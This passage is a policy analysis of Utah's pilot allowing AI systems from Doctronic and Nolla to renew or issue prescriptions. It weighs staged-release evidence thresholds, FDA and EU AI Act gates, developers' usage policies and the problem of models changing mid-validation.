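The Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Nolla's gate requires fewer cases, although the office itself says that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one. Even after a hundred cases without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. The lower requirement may still be reasonable, because the app covers only adults with mild enough acne and picks from approved treatments, and a wrong cream usually does less damage than a wrong blood thinner.

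Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its program's recommendations in real cases. This figure is more relevant than Doctronic's refill data would have been, because it concerns Nolla's own product. But it comes from the company and doesn't show how often the app would miss a disease that looks like acne.

The clearest use of evidence from another task came at the start of the refill programme. Doctronic's proposal cited a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is different from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years. The first comparable figure for refills was 91%. The two measures aren't identical, but the drop is a good reason to require local results before a program works alone. Utah's application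 form, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, still allows applicants to cite the operation of similar products. This does little harm as long as such evidence qualifies a product only for the supervised phase.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, has warned that a system's use may also expand after an institution accepts it, because the vendor may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe and effective. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals, which a small office could struggle to examine as closely as the first. The office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals, and a working group of the medical board sees them before approval.

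### The case for letting AI prescribe

Supporters of the pilot argue first that the present system works badly. A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Some wait weeks or months for a first appointment. A renewal through Doctronic costs about $4, while a video visit with one of its physicians costs $39. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives Nolla's starting price as $4.99 a month. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors who renew prescriptions by email do it unpaid, on top of a crushing workload.

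A common estimate links missed medication to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Nobody has shown how many of those patients would use an AI service, or how many would take their pills if they did. The people who find it hardest to see a doctor may also struggle to photograph a label and complete an online identity check.

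Patients can already get renewals in Phase One, so continuing human review doesn't deny them the service. It mainly makes growth more expensive for the company. If a physician costs $120 an hour and takes two minutes to review a renewal, the review uses up the entire $4 fee. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reach Phase Three, and the public has a reason to want that too, if it is safe.

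### Other gates and the tasks they cover

Utah's agreements suspend only state rules, so federal law still applies. American and European regulators also impose deployment gates. The companies that develop the models do too, but their gates are much weaker.

| Gate | Who must show what | For which tasks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | The maker, that the product is safe and effective or equivalent to one already on sale | The product's stated medical use | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale |
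| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The provider, that it controls the risks and meets accuracy measures set in advance | Listed uses such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and regulated products such as medical devices | Often the provider itself; an outside body for most medical devices that need one |
| Developers' usage policies | The customer, nothing before starting | Legal, medical and other sensitive uses | The developer, by monitoring use |

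In the United States, enforcement depends largely on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some programs that advise health professionals, provided the professional can examine the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance from January 2026, the FDA interprets this exclusion somewhat more generously than before. This helps the makers of programs like Penda's AI Consult, which leaves the decision to a clinician. An AI that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy before any professional has looked at them seems to fall outside the exclusion.

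Doctronic regards its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same question of whether the product is a device that needs federal review. If the FDA stays out, Utah's small office is the main gate for both companies.

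FDA review can be light. Most devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing one, usually without a new clinical trial. But the maker has to state what the product is for, and generally has to apply again to sell it for a new medical purpose. This makes it harder for a company to use a product's success on one task to start selling it for another.

The EU's rules address the problem more directly. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and design them to allow human oversight. If a company puts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use, the law treats that company as the provider, with all the provider's duties. For example, a clinic that started using a chatbot to rank emergency patients couldn't leave the responsibility with the chatbot's developer.

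These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them because technical standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, so as of December 2026 nobody has to meet them yet. Even once they apply, they won't cover many of the cases in the previous sections. The law's high-risk category for justice covers systems that help judges, but not those that help lawyers write briefs. Customers generally have to be told that a customer-service chatbot is an AI, but its owner doesn't have to show how often it misstates the refund policy.

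The developers' policies cover some of these gaps, at least in writing. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to provide tailored legal or medical advice without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review such output before it reaches consumers. Neither company asks for test results first. Both can monitor how people use their models, but they usually can't see whether a lawyer read an answer before her client did. The lawyers in *Mata* cited six cases that didn't exist, yet they would arguably have satisfied OpenAI's rule because they were licensed and involved throughout.

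### When a gate turns into paperwork

A company can meet all of a regulator's requirements with documents and still not know how often its product fails. Ontario's AI note-takers passed a formal process in which a poor accuracy score could not disqualify them. The EU's self-assessments could also let unreliable products through, because the provider chooses the thresholds and, for most of the listed uses, judges its own results. A gate needs at least one result, agreed beforehand, that would stop the deployment, and someone other than the applicant must be able to see the data.

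Utah's gate only partly meets that standard. The office can refuse to let Doctronic advance, it has removed drugs, and outside reviewers are checking the figures. But nobody outside the office can tell in advance which agreement rate would make it refuse. The legislature also gave the office a mixed mission, to protect the public and foster innovation. Officials deny any interest in a particular company's success, and nothing suggests otherwise, but the pilot is the office's best-known project, and it would be awkward for the office to report that it had failed.

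### Comparing the delay with current practice

Delaying a launch can also lead to deaths. Suppose a refill service prevents serious harm to 2 in every 1,000 patients by keeping them on their medicine. If its mistakes seriously harm 1 in 1,000, every month of delay harms patients on balance, but if they seriously harm 4 in 1,000, launching does more harm than waiting. The first 250 cases can't show which rate is correct, because the chance of seeing no serious harm from mistakes is 78% at the lower rate and still 37% at the higher one. Over 1,250 cases, those chances fall to 29% and under 1%.

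This is a strong argument for staged release. Patients get the service while the evidence accumulates, and few of them are exposed to the unknown risk. But staged release works only if reviewers can recognise a harmful mistake, and in Phase Two they have to do so before the patient has taken many of the pills. Phase Three offers less protection. If the program renews 720 prescriptions a month and 3% of them are inappropriate, a sample of 5–10% would contain only one or two of the 22 inappropriate renewals.

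Critics of gates also object that nobody makes doctors pass such a test. In many practices, a covering physician works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, based on pharmacy records alone. The office argues in its memo that demanding a full medical history from the AI would hold it to a higher standard than some human channels meet. But it concedes that pharmacists often know their customers and can see them, and that an incomplete record matters most in long-term illness.

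Doctors' poor checking of renewals is a reason to measure their error rate as well as the AI's. Utah could collect ordinary renewals from several clinics, mix them with Doctronic's, and have physicians grade them without knowing which were which. If doctors renewed prescriptions inappropriately 5% of the time and the AI 3%, requiring a human decision would do more harm than good. There is currently no good national figure even for how closely doctors review each renewal. A company that wants approval has a reason to pay for such a comparison, but it shouldn't choose the clinics.

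### Models that change before the test ends

Validation takes months, and developers may release several models in that time. If patients request 20 renewals of eye drugs a month, that group of drugs will take more than a year to reach 250 prescriptions, longer than the first term of Doctronic's agreement. The group might never leave Phase One if every new model reset the count, but if no change reset it, patients could get a different program from the one physicians approved. Doctronic's agreement provides for continuous improvement of the system and doesn't require a new Phase One when the model changes, though the office can impose extra safeguards.

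The FDA's partial answer is the **predetermined change control plan**, in which a device's maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU's law has a similar provision for changes the provider planned at the first assessment. Such a plan suits a company that retrains an image-reading program on scans from new hospitals. A plan for replacing one general language model with another would be harder to write, since nobody knows beforehand how the new model will behave.

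A company can also keep the old version running while it tests the new one, so patients continue to get the version that has passed. Suppose both versions process the same 1,000 requests and reach the same decision on 950. Physicians need to examine only the other 50, rather than all 1,000, to find out which version is better. If the old version was right in 91% of cases, the new one must be right in at least 86%.

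The method is less reliable for a chatbot than for a program that reads scans. A new version may ask different questions, so patients' answers to the old one can't fully test it, and some patients would have to be interviewed by both. Developers eventually retire old models, so a company that depends on one needs to start testing the replacement well before then, or have enough physicians to resume reviewing every prescription when the old model is retired.
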